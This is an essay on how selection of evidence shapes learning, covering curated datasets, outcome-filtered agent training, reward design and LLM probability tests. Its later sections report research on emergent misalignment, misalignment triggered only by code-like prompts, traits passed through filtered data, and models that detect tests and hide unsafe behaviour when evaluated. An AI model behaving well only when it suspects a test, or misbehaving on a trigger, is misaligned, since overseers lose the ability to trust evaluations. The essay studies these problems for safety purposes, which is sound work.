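Sometimes a learner can still imitate an expert who saw facts that are hidden from the learner. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test for whether this is possible, based on the causal diagram. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, so the learner may be able to infer it from the effects of its own early actions.

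Imitation is riskier if the hidden facts become more or less common after training. Suppose the prize was in box 1 in 90% of the expert's records but is there only 10% of the time when the model plays. A model that copies the expert's frequencies will open the right box only 18% of the time. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that such shifts often make expert records useless for imitation. An agent that also receives rewards for its own actions can still learn the best behaviour.

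## Training data and training episodes as selected evidence

Most training data reach a learner because someone chose to include them. Engineers drop photographs that people can't identify, keep program runs that scored well, and write examples to make a point. So what a learner can infer from an example depends partly on what else the same people would have kept.

### Images whose labels everyone agreed on

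CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small labelled photographs for training image classifiers. The students who labelled it had instructions to leave out a doubtful image rather than risk including it. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, asks how this should affect what a network learns. In his simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. Let p(y) be the probability, according to a candidate network, that one person gives the image the label y. Then

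probability that the image is kept with label y = p(y)^S

probability that the image is discarded = 1 − the sum of p(y)^S over all labels

Suppose three people label a photograph of an animal. Network A predicts a 99% chance that each person will say "cat", and network B predicts a 50% chance of "cat" and a 50% chance of "dog".

| Event | Under A | Under B | Ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97% | 25% | 3.9 |
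| The label is "cat", given that they agree | almost 100% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Both of these | 97% | 12.5% | 7.8 |
| They disagree | 3% | 75% | 0.04 |

A single person's label would favour A by only 1.98 to 1. A label that three people agree on favours A by the cube of that, 7.8 to 1, so the agreement multiplies the ratio by about 3.9. Agreement is evidence that the image is a clear case, even before anyone learns which label they chose.

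Published data sets leave out the discarded images in the bottom row, each of which would favour B by about 25 to 1. A learner that raises its likelihoods to the power S and ignores the discards therefore favours networks that treat every image as clear. The remedy for journals was to divide by the overall chance that a case gets through. That can't be done here because nobody knows what all the candidate images looked like.

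### Cold posteriors and their rival explanations

Aitchison's formula resembles a method that already worked but lacked a good justification. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of a single value for each. In theory, it should predict best with the posterior given by Bayes' rule. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that it often predicts better with a *cold posterior*, which raises the posterior to the power 1/T for a temperature T below 1 and then rescales it. At T = 1/3, every image counts three times. The prior does too, but for the usual bell-curve priors this only changes their width. Aitchison's model gives roughly the same weighting if three people agreed on each label.

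He tested the idea on galaxy photographs that about 50 volunteers each had classified, comparing a random sample with the galaxies on which volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature changed the error rate by a factor of about 3 on the high-agreement set, but by only about 20% on the random sample. When he added random errors to CIFAR-10's labels, the benefit of cooling shrank and eventually reversed. In a third test, he trained a network on about 50 people's labels for each CIFAR-10 image instead of one, and cooling then made little difference. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because using 50 labels makes the data count about 50 times as much. That is nearly the same as cooling, so it would reduce the benefit of further cooling whatever caused that benefit.

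The main evidence against curation as the general explanation comes from Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, both curated, and found that T = 1 was close to the best temperature. Cooling helped once they added *data augmentation*, the common practice of training on altered copies of each image. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) also found no benefit from cooling without augmentation, using a method that computes the posterior far more accurately but takes far more computation. According to Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, naive augmentation gives the real images too little weight, and cooling corrects this.

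Augmentation doesn't fully explain the effect either. Wenzel and colleagues had seen it in a network trained to classify film reviews without augmentation. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) handles augmented images in a more principled way and finds that cooling still helps. Noci and colleagues also produced the effect just by training on a smaller random subset of the data. Curation predicts the same best temperature for any amount of data, whereas a bad prior does more damage when there is less data to outweigh it. Approximating the posterior may also cause the effect. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows cases in which cooling an approximate posterior recovers the exact posterior's predictions.

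Marek and colleagues conclude that the cold posterior effect has several causes, all of which seem to make the network overestimate the noise in the labels. Using a prior that favours confident predictions, they nearly matched a cold posterior's performance without cooling (T = 1). Aitchison also expected several causes and advised caution about cooling.

Noci and colleagues produced the effect through curation alone, using trained networks in place of the labellers. But cooling helped only when they filtered both the training and test images, and Aitchison's simulations gave a similar result. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from testing on easy cases. A network that will be given only clear images should be confident, but the same confidence could be a mistake on unfiltered photographs.

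### Runs kept because they succeeded

Selection can also depend on outcomes. One way to train an agent is to record many attempts at a task and teach a model to predict the next action, given the score the attempt eventually got. To use the model, someone specifies a high score and the agent takes the actions the model predicts. *Decision Transformer* is a well-known example.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails when luck affects the score. In their example, an agent has three options. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble, and never pays exactly 1. The records come from an agent that chose at random, so 300 attempts would give:

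| Option | Attempts | Attempts that scored 1 | Share of those that scored 1 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 100 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Gamble that can pay 1 | 100 | 50 | 1/3 | −2.5 |
| Other gamble | 100 | 0 | 0 | below 0 |

A model asked for a score of 1 copies these proportions. It gambles a third of the time, so its average score is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17. In the selected records every gamble succeeds, because the filter removed the losses. With more such records, the model would match the same proportions more closely.

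The filter helps somewhat, since it lowers the share of the bad gamble relative to the safe option from one half to one third. Collecting new attempts from the trained model and filtering again would lower it to one fifth, then one ninth. But a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring attempts can make things worse. If the gamble paid 2 when it succeeded, those attempts would all be gambles, and a model trained on them would never choose the safe option.

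The model has learned the probability of each action given success, but choosing actions well requires the probability of success given each action. Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way reliably achieves a goal only if selecting the attempts that reached it doesn't change how the environment appears to respond to actions. Fully predictable environments always meet this condition, and most of the standard benchmarks were nearly predictable, so they hid the problem.

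Their fix, called ESPER, replaces each attempt's score with an average:

1. It sorts the attempts into groups, and trains the grouping so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help to predict the environment's random events.
2. It calculates the average score of each group.
3. It trains the model to predict actions from the group's average instead of the attempt's own score.

In the example, the groups are the three options. Every attempt at the first gamble is now labeled −2.5, including those that scored 1, so requesting a score of 1 leads only to the safe option. ESPER averaged 1.0 in this game, while a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 even with the best choice of requested score. In a version of the puzzle game *2048*, where 1.0 was also the maximum, ESPER averaged 0.81 and the Decision Transformer averaged 0.57.

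ESPER needs the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. If someone has deleted the failures, the remaining records aren't enough to identify which successes were lucky. ESPER also relies on a reasonably good model of the environment. A standard method that estimates the average value of each action also fixes the problem in the gambling game, where it too scored 1.0.

### Whether a person is teaching or just acting

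People produce much of the data that machines learn from, and what their behaviour shows depends on why they produced it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) describe a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and watches a person walk to a destination to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A person who only wants to get there never walks on the grass if it is forbidden, and chooses grass or pavement with equal probability if both are allowed. A person who is trying to teach the robot always walks on the grass when it is allowed, to show the robot that it is.

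Suppose the robot is initially 50% sure that the grass is forbidden, and then sees the person take the pavement. If the person is just walking, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of that hypothesis, so the robot should be 67% sure. If the person is teaching, the robot should be certain. Weak and strong sampling differ in the same way, though a teacher is an even more helpful source.

The two possible mistakes are not equally bad. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a walker is only 67% sure of something true. A robot that mistakes a walker for a teacher is certain that the grass is forbidden, and wrong one time in three. Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering is general. In any task where the person and the robot share the same goal, the four combinations rank as follows, with ties possible:

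1. A teacher, with a robot that expects teaching
2. A teacher, with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour
3. An ordinary actor, with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour
4. An ordinary actor, with a robot that expects teaching

The first beats the second because its robot responds as well as possible to a teacher. The second beats the third because teaching, by definition, works better than ordinary behaviour for a robot that expects ordinary behaviour. The third beats the fourth because its robot responds as well as possible to an ordinary actor.

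The ranking doesn't settle which assumption a robot should make, because assuming that people are teaching should still work better on average if nearly everyone is. Milli and Dragan tested this with data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or dangerous, and a robot had to infer which were safe. Some participants only played, while others knew that a learner would watch and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. In both groups, the robot that expected ordinary behaviour did at least as well as the one that expected teaching, although its lead in the teaching group was not statistically significant.

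Part of the reason is that people vary. A model of teaching fitted only 70% of the would-be teachers better than a model of ordinary play. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the robot that expected teaching still did better, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a more accurate model that allowed for a mixture of teaching and ordinary play didn't help. A model can be better at predicting people's actions but worse at identifying their goals, because the second task depends on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another.

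### A stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants

A designer can also tell an agent its goal directly, by writing a reward function that scores each outcome. An agent that maximises this function treats it as a complete definition of the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats it as a report of the goal that the designer wrote with particular situations in mind.

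In their example, Alice is building a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. She leaves lava out because she doesn't expect the robot to meet any. The robot later comes across lava, and by the literal reward it should drive straight through.

The protocol is a model of how Alice chooses what to write. The probability that she writes a particular reward, given what she truly wants, is proportional to

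exp(β × true value of the behaviour that this reward produces in the situations she had in mind)

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. To see how this works, suppose that β is 1 and that Alice either penalises grass or ignores it. If she truly dislikes damage to the grass, a robot that ignores grass costs her 2 and one that avoids it costs her nothing. If she doesn't mind, avoiding the grass costs her 1 for the detour and ignoring it costs nothing. She then penalises grass with probability 88% in the first case and 27% in the second, so a written penalty favours the first by about 3.3 to 1.

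Her test situations contained no lava, however, so a penalty for it would not have changed the robot's behaviour there. She had no more reason to write one if she would hate to lose the robot than if she wouldn't care. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the robot should keep its prior beliefs about lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated maps of dirt and grass, adding 5% lava after the reward was fixed. A robot that reasoned this way drove into lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. The robot kept this advantage with only raw sensor readings and no category for lava, but the task became much harder if it first had to classify each patch as one of the terrains Alice knew about.

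The update alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximises its expected reward uses only the average of its beliefs and will still drive through if lava's average reward is zero. The robots in the experiment planned for the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones. This made them avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as "a giant pot of gold", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that asking the designer would be better. The method also requires the robot to know which situations the designer considered, and it assumes that her mistakes are random, whereas a real designer may keep making the same one.

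*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to a designer who writes a separate reward for each of several test situations. It assumes that each reward depends only on what she wants and on the situation she wrote it for, so the robot can multiply the rewards' likelihoods.

### The reason behind an example

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with code containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This behavior is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of misaligned answers at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. As a control, Betley and colleagues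 trained models on similar insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. They found no emergent misalignment in these models.

Suppose a helpful assistant would slip a hidden flaw into its code once in 100 requests, and a malicious one 50 times in 100. In Bayesian terms, each flawed answer then favours malice by 50 to 1. But if a teacher asks for flawed code to show a class, both assistants will nearly always supply it, so the ratio is about 1 and the same code is almost no evidence of malice.

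Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a technique. Before training, they add to each example an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when they use the model. In one test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code almost eliminated emergent misalignment, although the models still learned to write insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction "explains away" the apparent malice.

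They also propose a more mechanical account, in which training changes a model more when it predicts the data poorly, so an instruction that makes the answers predictable leaves less to change. In one experiment, an instruction that relied on an invented fact, such as that a character called Alice writes in capitals, worked only if earlier training had taught the model that fact, so the model's predictions matter more than the wording. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the unwanted behaviour in an untrained model. However, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in tests of emergent misalignment such instructions often failed to bring out the behaviour at all, perhaps because the original models refused.

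Later tests complicate the Bayesian explanation. For *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked them general questions. In one condition, they also told the models to write their answers as Python strings, as if they were code.

| Share of insecure code in training | Model | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, code-like prompt |
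|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A Bayesian can accommodate this, because the helpful conversations rule out an assistant that is always malicious but not one that is malicious only around code. It is harder to explain why GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version showed significant misalignment when a prompt said that the task was for educational purposes. If that purpose had given the model an innocent explanation for the flaws, mentioning it again shouldn't bring out malice. After inoculation, instructions that resembled the training instruction could also trigger misalignment, even when they meant the opposite.

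The Bayesian reading could accommodate these results by adding hypotheses such as "malicious whenever the prompt looks like this", but it could accommodate the opposite results in the same way, so it predicts neither. It also doesn't explain why flawed code should be evidence of general malice rather than of carelessness, and it doesn't obviously account for an experiment in which Tan and colleagues trained models on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music and still got some emergent misalignment. So far it describes the findings more than it explains them. Its best support is that it fits the original control and the success of inoculation, but the account based on surprise fits both as well.

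There are other accounts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work suggesting that general misalignment is a more stable solution for training to find than a narrow habit. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the accounts can't be compared because the evidence for each comes from different models and data, and it treats the question as open.

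The rate of emergent misalignment also varies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. In another study, the rates were well under 1%, and models trained on the educational version of the insecure code were misaligned more often than models without this training but less often than models trained on the plain version.

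The source of training data can matter even when a reader can find nothing wrong with its content. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The experimenters removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. Someone who filters training data by content alone would miss this problem, but they could catch it if they had a record of which model produced the data.

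### Whether the episode is a test

An agent can ask why it is in a particular situation, just as it can ask why it received a particular example. Suppose 1% of an agent's episodes are tests and the rest are real use. The agent finds an unlocked file of passwords that would help it finish a task. Testers like this scenario, so it occurs in 1 test in 50, but in only 1 real episode in 100,000. In a million episodes, that makes:

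| Kind of episode | Number | With the password file |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 10,000 | 200 |
| Real use | 990,000 | about 10 |

The odds are about 20 to 1 that the agent is in a test, even though tests are rare and nothing in the scenario has to look artificial. Making each test more realistic would not change these odds. They would be even only if testers used the scenario in about 1 test in 1,000, which would defeat much of the purpose of testing for rare events.

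Language models do carry information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for all six the classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. At the best layer, a random test prompt scored higher than a random real one more than 70% of the time. This doesn't show that the models use the information. According to *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that awareness of tests increases with model size, and that models tend to hide unsafe behaviour under test conditions. But one of those studies found more deception on benchmark-style prompts than in natural conversation, so awareness doesn't always make a model look better.

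An agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass all 200 tests in the table, and so will an agent that always behaves well. The results therefore don't distinguish the two agents (the likelihood ratio is 1). This is one reason to train agents to behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested, because the 200 tests are then evidence about the 10 real cases.

Second, an agent that treats the scenario as a test will be right about 95% of the time but wrong in every real case. If it uses the passwords because it thinks nothing is at stake, it will use them in all 10 real cases. Needless caution in a test usually does very little harm, so a well-meaning agent should act as if the scenario were real even at odds of 20 to 1 that it is a test, provided the harm in a real case is more than 20 times the harm of needless caution in a test.

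This doesn't have to train an agent to ignore good evidence, which is one objection to it. The agent can believe, and say, that it is probably in a test and still do what it would do if it weren't, like a player who settles on a plan before the host opens a door and then keeps to it.

Training such an agent is harder. Every training episode is a kind of test, so a policy of behaving well only when tested earns the same reward as a policy of always behaving well, except in episodes that the agent takes to be real. A similar dependence can arise without anyone intending it. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the standard evaluations but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data.

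## Testing whether people and AI systems account for selection

An agent that answers "switch" to the Monty Hall problem may have worked out the answer from the host's protocol, or may only remember it. A test of whether people or AI systems account for selection needs to distinguish these cases.

### Designing the test

A sound test varies only the protocol and keeps the content of the reports the same. The tester tells the subject the protocol and computes the exact posterior for each version, so every version has a right answer. The familiar answer should be wrong in at least one version.

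Monty Hall is easy to adapt. Suppose that in every version the player picks door 1, the host opens door 3 and shows a goat, and the subject has to give the probability that the car is behind door 2:

| Host's protocol | Correct answer | Naive conditioning | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat behind another door, tossing a coin if he has a choice | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random and happens to show a goat | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
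| Opens a door only if the player has picked the car | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Only a subject who uses the protocol gets all three rows right. Anyone who remembers the puzzle would pass a test that used only the first row, and anyone who conditions naively would pass a test that used only the second.

The format of the reports should also stay the same, at least when the subjects are language models. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models evidence about a coin, either as a list of tosses or as a count of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin, so further tosses should sway a model equally either way. But depending on the model, a list of 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, and a count from 64 tosses carried as much as 9 to 151. A tester who used a list for one protocol and a count for another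 could mistake the effect of the format for a response to the protocol.

Seeing several versions of a problem can be a hint. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews an experiment in which people answered the first and third versions in the table. They did better when the two were printed side by side than when one followed the other. Printing versions side by side is useful for teaching, but a tester who wants to find out whether people notice the protocol unprompted should give each version to different people.

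### People and the host's protocol

Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, ran a test much like this with undergraduates. Each student read one of three versions, in all of which the player picked door 1 and the host showed a goat behind door 3. These are the answers to the first question, before anyone had mentioned what the host wanted:

| What the students read about the host | Best choice | Switched | Students |
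|---|---|---|---|
| He will open one of the other doors to reveal a goat | Switch | 19% | 54 |
| Nothing about his rule | Depends on the rule | 11% | 53 |
| He will open one of the three doors at random | Makes no difference | 18% | 56 |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. About 80% of students gave each closed door a probability of 1/2. That answer is correct in the third version and wrong in the first, so a tester who had used only the third would have concluded that most students understood the problem.

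Some students thought sensibly about the host's motives, even though few could calculate what his behaviour showed. Later questions told them whether he wanted the player to win or wanted to save the network money. In the version without a rule, 30% switched if he wanted the player to win and 11% if he wanted to save money. In the other two versions his wishes made little difference, which is right, because the rule left him almost no room to act on them.

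Saenen and colleagues cite a comparison across cultures in which 79% to 87% of people stayed with their first door. Increasing the number of doors makes people switch more often, but in one study most of those people still gave each of the two remaining doors a probability of 1/2. A tester should therefore ask for probabilities as well as choices.

Practice has a similar effect. *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* (Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson, 2015) reports that people who play repeatedly become more sensitive to how often each choice wins, but don't get better at Bayesian reasoning. Pigeons that play repeatedly end up switching more often than people do. A subject can evidently learn the best choice from the results without understanding how the host chooses which door to open.

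*Updating* (Baratgin and Politzer, 2010) offers an explanation of why people are so tempted to answer 1/2 in the Monty Hall problem. If someone picks a fruit at random from a basket of two bananas, two apples and a pear, and says it isn't a banana, the probability that it is the pear rises from 1/5 to 1/3. A listener gets the same answer by imagining that the bananas have been taken out of the basket. This shortcut usually gives the right answer, but in Monty Hall it means imagining a new game with only two doors, and the player forgets why the host opened the third. When Baratgin and Politzer made the structure of the problem explicit, 1/3 became the most common answer for the player's own door.

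### Not noticing the gap or not knowing how to fill it

People may ignore selection because they don't notice that anything is missing, or because they notice but don't know how to correct for it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two failures.

A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed more of the six numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. After a guess of "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, and added lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

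Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses "above", and is then shown 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, so each has an expected value of 70, and the best estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. A control group saw the same visible numbers plus a 70 for each hidden low number (or a 130 for each hidden high one). Both groups therefore had the same information, and any difference between their answers came from how people handled the hidden numbers.

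The difference was large. Participants who first saw a high number estimated too high, and those who first saw a low number estimated too low. Among those who answered consistently, 87% made either the full correction or none, so their typical answer in the example would be either 110 or 130.

Three further experiments suggest that many of the second camp never thought about the hidden numbers:

- Enke removed the selection by hiding four numbers at random. A hidden number should then count as 100, which takes no insight into selection, but many participants still averaged what they could see.
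- He made the visible numbers more awkward without changing the hidden ones. In one version, every number was 70 or 130. In another, the low numbers were still 70 but the high ones were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. After a guess of "above", a hidden number was a 70 in both versions, so correcting for it was equally easy. More people ignored the hidden numbers in the awkward version, even though they spent longer on it.
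- He added a reminder on the screen to think about the numbers that weren't shown. This cut the neglect by about half.

The reminder would have had little effect if people had already been thinking about the hidden numbers and just couldn't do the arithmetic. The half that remained could be people who saw the problem but couldn't solve it, or people who ignored the reminder.

### Where people do respond to how examples were chosen

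Even infants can take a selection process into account when the task is simple enough. *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) reports five experiments with infants of about 15 months. An experimenter took blue balls out of a box and made them squeak by squeezing them, then handed the infant a yellow ball. Infants were more likely to try squeezing the yellow ball if she had taken three blue balls from a mostly blue box than if she had taken them from a mostly yellow one.

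This makes sense as an inference about her protocol. If a quarter of the balls are blue, someone who picks without looking gets three blue ones only about once in 64 tries, so she was probably picking out blue balls on purpose, perhaps because the yellow ones don't squeak. If three quarters are blue, she would get three blue ones 27 times in 64, so they are no sign that she was choosing. The infants also adjusted when her actions gave direct clues to how she was picking.

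Adults are similarly sensitive to how examples are chosen. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes an experiment by the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum that comes close to the ideal design. Learners saw matched examples of a new word, supplied either by someone who knew what the word meant or by someone who didn't. They tended to generalize differently in the two conditions. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* likewise finds that people's judgements about categories depend heavily on how they think someone chose the examples.

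These results are evidence against a general blindness to protocols, but the tasks also require a less precise understanding of the protocol than Monty Hall does. A learner deciding how far to generalize can get the direction right with a rough idea of what the other person was doing. In Monty Hall, a player who only vaguely suspects a trick may wrongly keep the original door.

### AI systems and the golden sheep

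Language models have read about Monty Hall many times, so the original puzzle is a poor test of how they reason. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) therefore gave eight models 20 counterintuitive probability problems, rewording the well-known ones, along with 50 standard textbook exercises. The models were ChatGPT 5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1, GLM 5, Grok 4, Kimi 2.5, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 0.84.

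One of the problems reverses the Monty Hall answer. A car is behind one door and a sheep behind each of the other two. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a fortune to get it back, so the player wants this "golden" sheep and not the car. The host can't tell the sheep apart. After the player picks a door, he opens one of the others that hides a sheep, at random if there are two. The player sees that it is the ordinary sheep. In 600 such games, the expected counts are:

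| Behind the player's door | Games | Host shows the ordinary sheep | Golden sheep is then behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 200 | 200 | the player's door |
| Car | 200 | 100 | the other closed door |
| Ordinary sheep | 200 | 0 | (the host always shows the golden sheep) |

The player sees the ordinary sheep in 300 games, and the golden one is behind the player's own door in 200 of them, so staying wins with probability 2/3. The host follows the same rule as in the original puzzle, but the player now wants something that the host might have revealed. If the player has picked the car, the host reveals the golden sheep half the time, so seeing the ordinary sheep is evidence that the player has picked the golden one.

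The puzzle is well designed because each kind of mistake leads to a different answer. Someone who conditions naively rules out the open door and answers that switching makes no difference. Someone who repeats the famous solution answers that it is better to switch. Several models, which Avena and colleagues don't name, also gave this second answer.

The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 is weaker evidence about selection, because the two sets of problems differ in more than whether intuition misleads. A better-controlled comparison used well-known paradoxes and disguised versions with the same structure. The models were almost perfect on most of the originals, and their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognised the originals in the disguised versions, so the effect of familiarity may be larger than this drop. All these results come from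 models available in June 2026.

### AI systems that know the dependence between reports

Newer models can do very well when the prompt spells out the protocol. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models count the same evidence twice when several reports come from one source. In each of 2,976 cases, the model had to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between the errors of reports from the same source varied from 0 (the reports err independently) to 1 (they always agree). The prompt gave all the relevant numbers, so each case had an exact posterior and the model didn't have to discover the dependence.

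A single report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. Three agreeing reports from one source should multiply them by 6.4 if they err independently, but still only by 1.9 if two of them are copies. The table compares the correct factors with those implied by the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5:

| Correlation between one source's reports | Correct factor for three that agree | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
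|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

Haiku gave agreement too much weight throughout, and it treated three copies almost like three independent reports. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and stayed too close to the prior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. These two could reason before they answered, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, so the comparison doesn't show whether their better results came from the models themselves or from reasoning.

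Li and colleagues' coin experiment suggests that reasoning affects how models weigh evidence. When the models first wrote out the numbers of heads and tails, they gave 64 tosses about as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones, whether the tosses came as a list or a summary. The models' errors came more from not putting the evidence into a form they could use than from lacking a rule.

Shao and colleagues also tried the common remedy of telling the model to use only the first report from each source. This is correct when the reports are copies, but when they err independently, it discards four of the six pieces of evidence. In that case Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their typical error rose from nearly zero to about 21 percentage points. Luna followed it exactly in only 165 of 744 cases, yet its answers improved slightly. Haiku's answers got worse when the reports were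 independent and better when they were copies. A blanket rule for discounting evidence can therefore make a good reasoner worse, and a tester who only checks whether the model obeyed the rule will miss this.

### Motives and missing material

In ordinary use, nobody tells a model the protocol, so it has to infer that a source has reasons to be selective. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested this in three steps in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025).

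In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a quantity from a noisy image and then saw another player's number. The models moved their estimates further towards that number if they had "spied" the player's real answer than if the player had offered the number as advice. They also gave more weight to a partner's number than to a competitor's. People show the same pattern.

In the second test, a person recommended a product, and the tester kept the recommendation the same but changed who the person was and how much they would earn from it, from nothing to a large sum. Wu and colleagues compared the AI models' answers with a mathematical model of a listener who allows for a speaker's goodwill and incentives. For models that answered without extended reasoning, the correlation with the mathematical model was above 0.78, and the correlation with human answers was above 0.9.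 For reasoning models, the correlation with the mathematical model was lower, from 0.32 to 0.72.

The third test used 300 real sponsored adverts from YouTube videos. The correlation between the models' answers and the mathematical model fell below 0.2, partly because the extra material in the adverts distracted the models from who was speaking and why. When Wu and colleagues changed the prompt to draw attention to intentions and incentives, the answers came substantially closer to the mathematical model. The changed prompt added no facts about the speaker, so its effect, like that of Enke's reminder, suggests a failure to notice more than a failure to reason.

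Models can struggle to notice missing material even when they have the full version to compare. *AbsenceBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can list what was removed from a text when given both the original and the edited copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 70%, even though the texts averaged only about 5,000 tokens. Stronger models have appeared since then, but noticing what is missing from selected evidence is harder because the reader has no original to check against.

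### One-sided sets of ordinary documents

An AI agent that searches for information usually sees only what a search engine or recommendation system has picked for it. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) measured how much this selection can change an agent's decisions. A language model wrote the pool of evidence, 100 short posts for and against remote work that were balanced for strength of argument and heatedness of tone. None contained an instruction or an obvious falsehood.

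In the first experiment, Llama 3.2-3B read 50 posts and then recommended office work, a hybrid policy or remote work. After a balanced set, or one that favoured remote work, it recommended remote work in all 50 trials. After a set with 40 posts for the office and 10 neutral ones, it recommended a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 trials. Rearranging a balanced set so that the office posts came last had no significant effect. Gemma 4-e4b recommended a hybrid policy after every set, but this consistency isn't evidence that it accounts for selection, because it may not have taken the posts into account at all.

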